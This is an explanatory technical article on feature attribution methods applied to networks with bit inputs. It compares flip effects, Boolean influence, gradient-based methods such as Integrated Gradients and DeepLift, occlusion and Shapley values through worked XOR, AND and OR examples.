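# Which input bits does a neural network rely on? Feature attribution and the effect of averaging

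## What does it mean for a network to rely on an input bit?

Feature attribution techniques divide the credit for one output of a neural network among the network's inputs, or features. Each feature receives a number called its attribution score. People use these scores to find out what a network has learned. For example, if a network can tell ciphertext (the output of an encryption algorithm) from random bits, it has learned some regularity in the ciphertext, and a cryptographer will want to know which bits carry it. Each score applies to one feature in one sample, so people usually average the scores over many samples and rank the features by their averages.

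Attribution rankings are easier to check for input bits than for pixels or words, because a bit can only be 0 or 1. Anyone who doubts a bit's score can flip the bit and run the network again. The literature uses "relies on" in at least four senses, and how to interpret the result depends on which one is meant.

### The number to explain

A trained network with n input bits is a fixed function f that maps a string of n zeros and ones to a number. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of how much each feature of an input x contributes to the output, relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is a comparison input that represents the absence of the features.

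A classifier's output can mean either its raw scores or its probabilities. The classifier computes a raw score (the logit) for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities, using the softmax function for several classes or the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), for a single yes-or-no answer. The choice of output affects how important a bit appears, because the conversion shrinks differences at the extremes. Suppose a bit always adds 3 to the raw score. If the score was 0, the probability rises from 50% to 95%. If the score was already 3, the probability rises only from 95% to 99.8%, and the bit looks almost irrelevant.

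Most methods explain the raw score, as do Sarpong and Commey (2026) in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, though *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes this choice as still under debate. The case against raw scores is that part of them can be arbitrary. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) added the same term to the raw scores of all classes in an image classifier. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities did not change, but the attribution maps for the raw scores were badly distorted. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) mostly favors probabilities, except for methods whose gradients tend to vanish. In a network with a single sigmoid output, each probability corresponds to exactly one raw score, so the raw score cannot change without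 changing the probability, and the choice between them is only a choice of scale.

### Four meanings of reliance

Someone who claims that a network relies on a bit may mean any of these:

- The output changes if the bit flips and all other bits stay put. This is a fact about the function f at one input.

- The bit contributed to this output. That is a claim about shares: the output differs from the baseline output by some amount, and the bit accounts for part of it. A different baseline gives a different share.

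- Accuracy falls without the bit. Here the right answers come in as well as the network, and "without" needs a definition. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shuffles the bit's values among the samples and compares the error before and after. Other methods retrain the network with the bit left out.

- The bit is informative in the data, whether or not the network uses it. No network appears in this claim at all.

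The last meaning can be split further. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes features that are informative on their own from features that are informative given all the others. Its example is XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are independent and fair, knowing one does not help in guessing the XOR, but the two together determine it. A near-copy of a useful feature, by contrast, is informative on its own but adds nothing once the original is known.

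Two identical bits are enough to distinguish all four meanings. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses two bits, here called a and b, that are equal in every sample. Each is 1 with probability 1/2, and the function is f = a. Flipping a always changes the output, and flipping b never does.

To measure contributions, Janzing and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the difference between the output and its average, 1/2, among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of revealing it, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. The result depends on how one fills in the bits not yet revealed. If a bit's value is drawn from the overall distribution, regardless of the bits already known, a gets +1/2 or −1/2 and b gets 0. If its value must fit the bits already known, revealing b also reveals a, so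 the two bits share the credit equally, at +1/4 or −1/4 each, even though the function never uses b.

Now suppose the right answer also equals a. Shuffling a drops the accuracy from 100% to 50%, while shuffling b doesn't change it. Retraining without a doesn't lower the accuracy either, because the new network can use b. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise derives a score of 0 for leaving out either of two features that determine each other. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that this zero is technically correct but expect people to misread it as proof that the prediction doesn't depend on the feature. In the data, a and b are equally informative, since either one alone predicts the answer perfectly.

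Bits like a and b are redundant because they carry the same information, and the network can use either. Training could equally have produced f = b, or the average of the two, and no test on real samples could distinguish these functions. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes the general point that equally accurate models can rely on one feature to very different degrees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that retraining with another random seed can reverse the ranking of two redundant features. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, mostly using ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks.

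Janzing and colleagues argue that b should get no credit, because the inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the relations among the corresponding things in the world, and changing b has no effect on f. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the answer depends on the purpose, and they ran an experiment for each side. In the first, they took data on applicants from a peer-to-peer lending site and reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average value. The model's estimate of the default risk fell much faster when the ranking gave credit only to features the model used. In the second, 40 genes out of 1,000 determined a simulated drug response, and the ranking that spread credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40. A question about a particular network is closer to the loan case, so b should score 0. Someone using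 the network to learn about a cipher may reasonably want to know about b as well.

A model can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the target. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that outputs x1 − x2, where x2 is an exact copy of x1 and neither is related to the target. On real samples the copies cancel and the output is always 0. Shuffling x1 breaks the cancellation and raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so the model depends on x1. The example also shows a weakness of any test that changes one feature alone. Inputs where x1 differs from x2 never occur in the data, and a network's behavior on them may have no bearing on how it makes its actual predictions.

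### The flip effect and its average

Of the four meanings, the flip is the easiest to pin down. Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, defines it as

Δᵢf(x) = f(x with bit i set to 1) − f(x with bit i set to 0).

A positive flip effect means that the network's output is higher when the bit is 1 than when it is 0, whichever value the bit has in the sample. Computing the effect requires two runs of the network and no baseline.

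In the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics that studies functions of bits, the average size of Δᵢf(x), the change in output from flipping bit i, is called the bit's influence. When the output is 0 or 1, a bit is pivotal at x if flipping it changes the output, and *Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) defines the bit's influence as the probability that it is pivotal for a random input. This definition extends naturally to real-valued outputs in two ways, as L1 influence, the mean of |Δᵢf(x)|, or as L2 influence, the mean of its square. The two are equal for 0/1 outputs, since 0 and 1 are their own squares, but they can rank bits differently for a network's raw score, because squaring favors bits with rare but large effects. *On the sum of L1 influences* (Bačkurs and Bavarian, 2013) codes bits as −1 and +1 and halves the difference, which rescales every bit's influence by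 the same factor and so doesn't change the L1 ranking.

Even in this simple setting, influence is not the only reasonable measure. In x OR y, which is 1 unless both bits are 0, flipping x matters only when y is 0, so the influence of x is 1/2. When both bits are 1, flipping x does nothing, yet it seems odd to say that x played no part. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) discusses a measure named blame, which gives partial credit to a bit that would become pivotal after flipping some other bits without changing the output. If a bit that needs one such flip earns half credit, the blame of x in x OR y is 5/8. The paper shows that influence and blame both satisfy certain basic requirements, such as a score of 0 for a bit the function does not depend on and 1 for a bit that alone decides the output, so those requirements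 do not determine which measure to prefer.

Flip effects can give local scores, which concern one sample, or a global ranking of the features for the network as a whole. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), which studies networks that learn from noisy bitstrings, uses both a local and a global measure. The sensitivity at an input x is the number of bits whose flip would change the output for x, while the influence of a bit is the effect of flipping it, averaged over all inputs.

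Going from local to global scores takes at least one average, over samples, and often more. Many attribution methods average over a set of baselines to produce each local score. Some people average the scores of several methods, and others train the network several times and average over the copies. Caraker and colleagues compute each feature's mean absolute score over the test samples for each of 25 tree ensembles, then average the 25 lists. Each average involves a choice, such as whether to take absolute values first, and that choice can change how the features rank.

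### An example with known flip effects

A small function makes these choices visible. Let

F = 3·x1 + x2 + (x3 XOR x4) + (x5 AND x6),

where x5 AND x6 equals 1 only when both bits are 1. There is a seventh input bit, x7, which F does not use. All seven bits are independent, so none of them are redundant. The bit x1 equals 1 in 10% of samples, and each of the others in 50%. F plays the part of a network's raw score, before any squashing.

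In the sample 0110101, read from x1 to x7, F = 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The flip effects are 3 for x1, 1 for x2, 1 for x3, −1 for x4, 0 for x5, 1 for x6 and 0 for x7. In this sample x5 looks as irrelevant as x7 because x6 is 0, which keeps the AND at 0 whatever the value of x5. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one bit depends on the value of another. Averaged over all samples, x5 and x6 have equal effects.

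| Bit | Flip effect | Average flip size | Average change when redrawn | Mean F with the bit at 1, minus mean F with it at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | always 3 | 3 | 0.54 | 3 |
| x2 | always 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x3 | 1 or −1, depending on x4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x4 | 1 or −1, depending on x3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x5 | 1 if x6 is 1, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x6 | 1 if x5 is 1, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
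| x7 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average flip sizes, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, are one standard of reliance, and the other two columns show how much the results change under a different one. *Every decision tree has an influential variable* uses a fresh draw of the bit's value instead of a flip, because a fresh draw also makes sense for features with more than two values. The fresh value for x1 is usually another 0, so it differs from the old one in only 18% of draws, compared with 50% for x2. Under this standard, x1's score is only 8% higher than x2's, rather than three times as large.

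The last column can be computed from a table of samples and outputs, without flipping any bits. Biau proves that it equals the L1 influence when the bits are independent and fair and the function is monotone, meaning that switching a bit from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. XOR is not monotone, and its inputs x3 and x4 drop to 0 in this column, the same value as the unused x7.

Ranking the bits by their contributions gives a different order again. Against a baseline of all zeros, the term 3·x1 adds 3 in a tenth of samples and nothing in the rest, or 0.3 on average, while x2 adds 0.5 on average. So x2 ranks above x1, although flipping x1 always changes F three times as much as flipping x2. Both rankings describe F correctly, but one is based on how much a flip would change F and the other on how much each bit added to the outputs that occurred.

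## How do gradient methods and DeepLift score a single bit?

Flipping the bits one at a time measures their effect directly, but it takes a separate run of the network for each bit. That is fast for a few dozen bits, but the best-known attribution methods come from work on images, where a network can have 150,000 inputs. These methods replace the flips with a gradient, which a computer can calculate for all inputs at once. Gradients treat a bit as an ordinary number that could also be 0.3, which causes most of the problems with using them on bits.

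### The gradient

The gradient of f at an input x is a list of n slopes. The slope for feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For 3·x1 + x2, the slopes are 3 and 1 at every input. In a neural network, the slopes usually vary with the input.

Here is a network small enough to work out by hand:

f(a, b) = relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1)

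The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. When a and b are bits, this network computes XOR. At (0,0), both relus give 0, so the output is 0. At (0,1) and (1,0), relu(a + b) gives 1 and relu(a + b − 1) gives 0, so the output is 1. At (1,1), they give 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2·1 = 0.

A relu has slope 1 where its argument is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. Multiplying the slopes and weights along each path from an input to the output, then adding the products, gives the whole network's slope for that input. At (1,1) both relus are active, so the slopes for a and b are both 1 − 2 = −1. This agrees with the flip effect, since switching a from 0 to 1 while b is 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this sum from the output backwards and finds all n slopes in a single pass.

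At (0,1), the gradient for a has the wrong sign. It is +1, although flipping a lowers the output by 1. The argument a + b − 1 is exactly 0 there, where relu has a kink and no slope, so software needs a convention. The usual one sets the slope to 0, which removes the term relu(a + b − 1) from the gradient. The same error occurs even where no convention is needed. The function relu(a + b) − (20/9)·relu(a + b − 1.1) is also XOR on bits, but the kink in its second term is away from all four inputs, and its slope for a at (0,1) is still +1. That slope correctly describes a small change in a, such as from 0 to 0.05, but a bit can only change from 0 to 1.

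### Saliency maps, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the size of their slopes. The saliency of feature i is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, and computing it for every feature takes one forward and one backward pass. They reasoned that the raw score is approximately linear near the image, with the slopes as weights, so a large slope marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. But a bit can only change by a full step between 0 and 1, so using its saliency to estimate the effect of flipping it assumes that the slope at one end of the step holds for the whole step.

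Saliency also drops the sign, so it cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) excludes saliency from its comparison of methods for this reason.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and scores feature i as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the same amount of computation. Ancona and colleagues credit the method to *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). In a linear model, the product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. A feature with a larger slope can add less than one with a smaller slope, as with x1 and x2 in the previous section's example.

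Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a bit a score equal to the gradient if the bit is 1, and a score of 0 if the bit is 0, however the network uses it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in images. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background never lights up on the map, even when the network correctly recognizes the ball.

Their own method, SmoothGrad, deals with noise. They found that the slopes of an image network can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they average the gradient over N noisy copies of the input:

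SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + noise)

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of the input values. Using more than 50 copies changed the result little. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass.

Noise of this size turns bits of 0 and 1 into values like −0.12 and 1.07. In the XOR network at (0,1), about half of the noisy copies have a + b below 1, where both slopes are +1, and the other half have a + b above 1, where both slopes are −1. SmoothGrad averages these slopes, so it scores both bits at about 0. The flip effects are −1 for a and +1 for b, so the score for a is still wrong after smoothing, and the score for b, which was right before, is now wrong too.

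### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can also vanish at an input where the features plainly matter. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a network that, on bits, is OR:

OR(a, b) = 1 − relu(1 − a − b)

At (1,1) the argument of the relu is −1, so both slopes are 0, like the flip effects. Yet the output is 1 rather than 0 because of these two bits. The output has saturated, meaning it has leveled off and no longer responds to its inputs.

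Saturation is common in large networks too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) scaled the brightness of thirty photographs up from zero. The classifier's score for the top class flattened out for every image, and for most at about a fifth of full brightness. In another photograph, of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera. Blacking out parts of that area raised the score slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997.

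Integrated Gradients, which the same three researchers developed, looks at the slopes along the way as well as at the end. It starts from a baseline x′, moves to the input x in a straight line, averages the slope for feature i over the journey, and multiplies by the distance the feature traveled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With (0,0) as the baseline, the path to (1,1) consists of the points (α, α). In the OR network, both slopes are 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each bit gets 1/2. In the XOR network, both slopes are +1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, so each bit gets 0. The scores depend heavily on the baseline, and a bit equal to its baseline value always gets 0.

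A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Each step requires computing one gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Using too few steps can give a bit a nonzero score even when the exact integral is 0. With m = 5, for example, the XOR network's slopes along the path are +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, so each bit gets −0.2 instead of 0.

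The approximation is easy to check because the exact scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′). That difference is 0 here, but the five-step scores add up to −0.4. The software library Captum can return this gap along with the scores. If the gap is too large, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends more steps or a more accurate rule for the numerical integral.

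The check relies on completeness, one of several properties, or axioms, by which Sundararajan and colleagues defend the method:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this. The function 1 − relu(1 − 2a) simply copies the bit a, but its slope is 2 at a = 0 and 0 at a = 1.

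- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets 0.

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

- Implementation invariance: two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs get equal scores, however differently they compute those outputs.

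Integrated Gradients is the only method that integrates slopes along a single path and has all of these properties. But if averaging over several paths is allowed, other methods have them too, including Shapley values, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the results seems "somewhat subjective".

The axioms also determine the attributions for XOR, but the result is unhelpful. The outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) are equal and the two bits are interchangeable, so every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give each bit an attribution of 0. Before averaging, the slopes of +1 and −1 along the path do show that the network responds to both bits. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* suggests inspecting these interior slopes individually as well as adding them up.

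### DeepLift

DeepLift (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) avoids the saturation problem without stepping along a path. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the input and on a baseline, which they call the reference, and record the value of every unit both times. They write Δt for the change in a unit t. They then assign each input a contribution to the change in the output, and the contributions must add up to that change. This is the completeness property, which they call summation-to-delta.

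DeepLift computes a multiplier for each feature, which is the feature's contribution divided by its change from the reference. A multiplier is like a slope, but it covers the whole step from the reference to the input. Multipliers combine as slopes do, by multiplying along each path through the network and adding over paths, so one backward pass is enough to compute them. DeepLift differs from gradient methods only in its rules for single units.

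For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is its weight. For a unit with a single argument z and output y, such as a relu, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δy/Δz. When the input to the XOR network changes from (0,0) to (1,1), a + b and relu(a + b) both go from 0 to 2, so the first relu's multiplier is 1. Over the same change, a + b − 1 goes from −1 to 1 and its relu goes from 0 to 1, so the second relu's multiplier is 1/2. The network weights the two relus by 1 and −2, so the multiplier for a is 1 − 2·(1/2) = 0, and the multiplier for b is the same. In the OR network, the rule gives each bit a multiplier of 1/2.

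Rescale can miss one of two features that work together. Take

min(a, b) = a − relu(a − b)

which is AND on bits. At (1,1) the argument a − b is 0, exactly as in the reference, so Δz is 0 and Δy/Δz has no value. DeepLift then falls back on the gradient, which is 0 at the kink by the usual convention. All the credit goes to a and none to b.

The RevealCancel rule repairs this by splitting Δz into its positive part Δz⁺ and its negative part Δz⁻. With g for the unit's function and z⁰ for its reference argument, the positive part gets

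Δy⁺ = ½·[g(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰)] + ½·[g(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − g(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

The positive part's contribution, Δy⁺, is the average of its effect alone and its effect once the negative part is in place. The negative part's contribution, Δy⁻, is calculated the same way with the roles swapped. In the example, a pushes the argument up by 1 and b pushes it down by 1. The upward push alone raises the relu from 0 to 1, but after the downward push it leaves the relu at 0, so Δy⁺ is 1/2. Swapping the roles gives a Δy⁻ of −1/2. The bit a ends up with a score of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and b also gets 1/2.

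Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on simulated DNA, with a network that had to recognize sequences containing two particular motifs together. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale occasionally missed one motif, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. However, RevealCancel can give credit to a push that would have crossed a unit's threshold on its own but didn't, and they got less noise with Rescale in the layers that scanned the DNA. For XOR at (1,1), RevealCancel changes nothing, since no unit receives a negative push. In practice there may be no choice between the rules, because Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists Rescale as the only one the library supports.

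For networks with several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues also propose subtracting each input's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. This cancels any arbitrary shift common to all the raw scores, which can otherwise distort their attributions.

| Method | Score of bit i | Cost for one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | size of the slope at x | 1 gradient |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ times the slope at x | 1 gradient |
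| SmoothGrad | average slope over noisy copies of x | 1 gradient per copy, often 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average slope from x′ to x | 1 gradient per step, often 20 to 300 |
| DeepLift | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the multiplier | 1 backward pass, plus forward passes for x and x′ |

### When the methods coincide

The table gives each method's scores for the XOR network, with (0,0) as the baseline for methods that use one. Each cell lists the score of a, then the score of b. By symmetry, the scores for (1,0) are those for (0,1) swapped.

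| Input (a, b) | Flip effect | Gradient | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift (Rescale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0,1) | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (1,1) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last two columns agree, as they must for a network this simple. Ancona and colleagues show that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinear unit replaced by its average slope between the reference and the input. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slope of the whole network. With a single layer of relus and a raw score as the output, each relu's argument changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the two averages are the same as long as the argument changes.

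With more layers they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that always give equal outputs:

relu(relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2)) and relu(relu(x1 − 1) − relu(x2))

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, with zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLift's Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for relu(relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2)), but 2 and −1 for the other network. DeepLift therefore lacks implementation invariance. The example also works for bits if x1 is replaced with three times a bit.

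Ancona and colleagues work out when the methods coincide exactly:

- If the network is linear, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, the last two with a zero baseline, all give each feature its weight times its value.

- If all the nonlinear units are relus and no unit adds a constant (a bias), gradient times input equals Rescale with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients joins them, because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and the slopes stay the same all the way from zero to x.

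The XOR network above has a bias of −1, which is why gradient times input differs from Integrated Gradients and DeepLift at (1,1).

Outside these cases, Ancona and colleagues found DeepLift a good, faster substitute for Integrated Gradients on most of their image and text networks. The exception was a recurrent network whose gates multiply values together, where the form of DeepLift they studied loses completeness. For the product a·b at (1,1), backpropagating the ordinary slopes gives 1 to each bit, a total of 2 for an output of 1.

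### Values between 0 and 1

All these methods use slopes at 0 and 1, or at points between or near them. If every input is a bit, the data, including the training set, contain no in-between points. Training determines the network's output at the corners of the cube, where every coordinate is 0 or 1. Its output elsewhere depends on the architecture and on chance.

Two networks can give the same outputs on all bit inputs and still have different gradients there. For example, relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) also computes XOR on bits. At (1,1) its slopes are 0 and 0, while the earlier network's are −1 and −1, which are the flip effects. At (0,1) its slopes are −1 and +1, which are the flip effects, while the earlier network's are +1 and +1. So each network's gradient is right at the input where the other's is wrong.

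Averaging along a path does not remove the problem. The functions a·b and a²·b have the same truth table, that of AND, because squaring a bit changes nothing. Their Integrated Gradients at (1,1) from (0,0) are different:

- For a·b, the slopes at (α, α) are α and α, and their averages are 1/2 and 1/2.

- For a²·b, the slopes are 2α² and α², and their averages are 2/3 and 1/3.

This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the axiom only covers networks with equal outputs for all inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues allow any list of real numbers as an input. The functions a·b and a²·b agree on bits, but at a = 1/2 and b = 1 the first gives 1/2 and the second gives 1/4, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. Someone who cares only about bits would want a stronger axiom that requires equal scores for functions with equal truth tables, which Integrated Gradients doesn't satisfy.

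Even without squared terms, two functions with the same truth table can get different scores, and a single relu is enough to show this. Both relu(a + b − 1) and relu(2a + b − 2) compute AND on bits, but Integrated Gradients and Rescale give a and b scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for the first, and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second. The scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because completeness fixes only their total. For example, adding 6·(a²·b − a·b) to a·b leaves the truth table unchanged but moves the scores to 1.5 and −0.5.

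The axiom's guarantee can fail for bits because it assumes that slopes exist along the path. The expressions a − relu(a − b) and b − relu(b − a) both equal min(a, b) for all real numbers, so the axiom requires them to give equal scores. But on the straight path from (0,0) to (1,1), a − b is always 0, which is where relu has its kink. Under the usual convention that relu has slope 0 there, the numerical sum gives a and b scores of 1 and 0 for the first expression, and 0 and 1 for the second. Trained weights rarely produce such an exact tie, so this is mainly a problem for hand-built test cases.

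The best evidence here on how much this matters in trained networks comes from genomics. DNA networks usually encode each position as four bits, one per letter, of which exactly one is 1. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, observe that a network can behave arbitrarily where the four numbers do not add up to 1, and that this adds random noise to the gradients. They found that the angle between the gradient and the region where the numbers do add up to 1 exceeded 60° at about 5–15% of positions and 30° at about 20–40%.

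The proposed correction is to subtract the average of the four slopes from each one. On simulated DNA with known motifs, this consistently improved saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Replacing one letter with another and rerunning the network needs no such correction, because every input is valid.

The remedy does not work for independent bits, because it discards a direction in which the data never vary, and n independent bits vary in all n directions. Even for DNA it solves only part of the problem, because a straight line from one letter to another still passes through mixtures of letters that never occur.

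*Gradients of Counterfactuals* defends the in-between points. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that reads molecules as zeros and ones, and they acknowledge that a scaled-down molecule is not a molecule. But they argue that the network's operations accept any real numbers, so values between 0 and 1 should not be a problem. They also speculate that scaling the input up switches on the relevant units one after another, so the method captures everything that led to the prediction. This is a fair reason to expect sensible scores in many cases, but not a guarantee, because two ways of writing AND already get different scores.

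One solution is to define the outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 instead of taking them from the network. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) considers interpolating across the cube so that the output changes linearly whenever a single bit goes from 0 to 1. Only one such interpolation exists for a given truth table, so the scores depend only on that table, and Integrated Gradients then equals the Shapley values. This requires the full truth table, which has 2ⁿ entries and is infeasible for a 64-bit ciphertext. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* comes to a similar conclusion from a practical perspective and recommends using Shapley values for discrete changes from the start.

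### Scores for the example function

The function F from the previous section needs a formula that accepts all real numbers before it has a gradient. We can write the XOR as x3 + x4 − 2·x3·x4 and the AND as x5·x6. Both are linear in each bit, so the gradient at every sample equals the flip effects. The first three rows of this table show the results for the all-ones input, where F = 5, with zeros as the baseline.

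| Score at the all-ones input | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 | x7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip effect | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient, polynomials | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, polynomials | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient, relus | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients, relus | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

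Integrated Gradients distributes the full 5. It gives half a point to each input of the AND and nothing to the XOR inputs x3 and x4, since the XOR is 0 both at the baseline and in this sample. x3 and x4 therefore have the same score as the unused x7, although flipping either one would raise F by 1.

The last two rows come from a version of F with the same truth table, in which relu(x3 − x4) + relu(x4 − x3) computes the XOR and relu(2·x5 + x6 − 2) computes the AND. The gradient now also gives 0 to the XOR bits and ranks x5 above x2, although every flip effect is unchanged.

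## How do occlusion and SHAP score a single bit?

Gradients can be misleading for bits because they depend on how the network behaves between 0 and 1. Occlusion and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) instead replace some of a sample's features with other values, run the network again and record how the output changes. If the replacement values are also bits, every run uses an input of zeros and ones. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time, while SHAP considers many combinations of features, which takes far more runs.

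### Occlusion

The occlusion score of feature i is the drop in the output when its baseline value replaces its actual value:

Occᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Occlusion comes from image recognition. Sarpong and Commey trace it to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across an image and recorded how the prediction changed at each position. In Captum, "feature ablation" means replacing separate features, and "occlusion" means replacing rectangular blocks. Here, occlusion means replacing a single bit. Scoring all n bits takes n + 1 runs of the network.

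Occlusion differs from a flip when the bit already has its baseline value. With a baseline of 0, a bit equal to 1 gets its flip effect as its score, but a bit equal to 0 always gets a score of 0, even if flipping it would change the output. One fix is to use the opposite of the bit's actual value as its baseline. The score is then the flip effect if the bit is 1, and minus the flip effect if it is 0. Another fix is to average over the values the bit takes in the data. If the bit is 1 in a share p of samples, its score is (1 − p) times the flip effect when it is 1, and −p times the flip effect when it is 0.

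In all these versions the other bits keep their actual values, so the scores need not add up to the right total. In the sample (1,1), with zeros as the baseline, AND and OR fail in opposite directions:

- For AND, replacing either bit lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each bit scores 1, which makes a total of 2 for an output of 1.

- For OR, replacing either bit changes nothing, because the other one is enough. Each bit scores 0, although without the two of them the output would be 0.

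These scores correctly describe the effect of changing a single bit, but as shares of the output they count the AND twice and miss the OR completely. An OR can hide a large group of bits. If a network outputs 1 whenever any of ten bits is 1, and all ten are 1, each bit scores zero. Captum can replace a group of features together, which would reveal their joint effect, but the user must already suspect which bits belong together.

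### The Shapley value

One can also start from the baseline and add features one by one, instead of removing them from the sample. For AND, the first bit added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each bit's contribution depends on the order. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley addressed this problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide a jointly earned profit among players. He averaged each player's contribution over all possible orders.

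Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. For now, all others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange those before it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

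For AND at (1,1), v is 1 if both bits are present and 0 otherwise. There are two orders:

- a, then b: a adds 0 and b adds 1.

- b, then a: b adds 0 and a adds 1.

Each bit's average is ½. The formula gives the same value. The empty set and {b} each have a weight of ½, so the score of a is ½·0 + ½·1 = ½.

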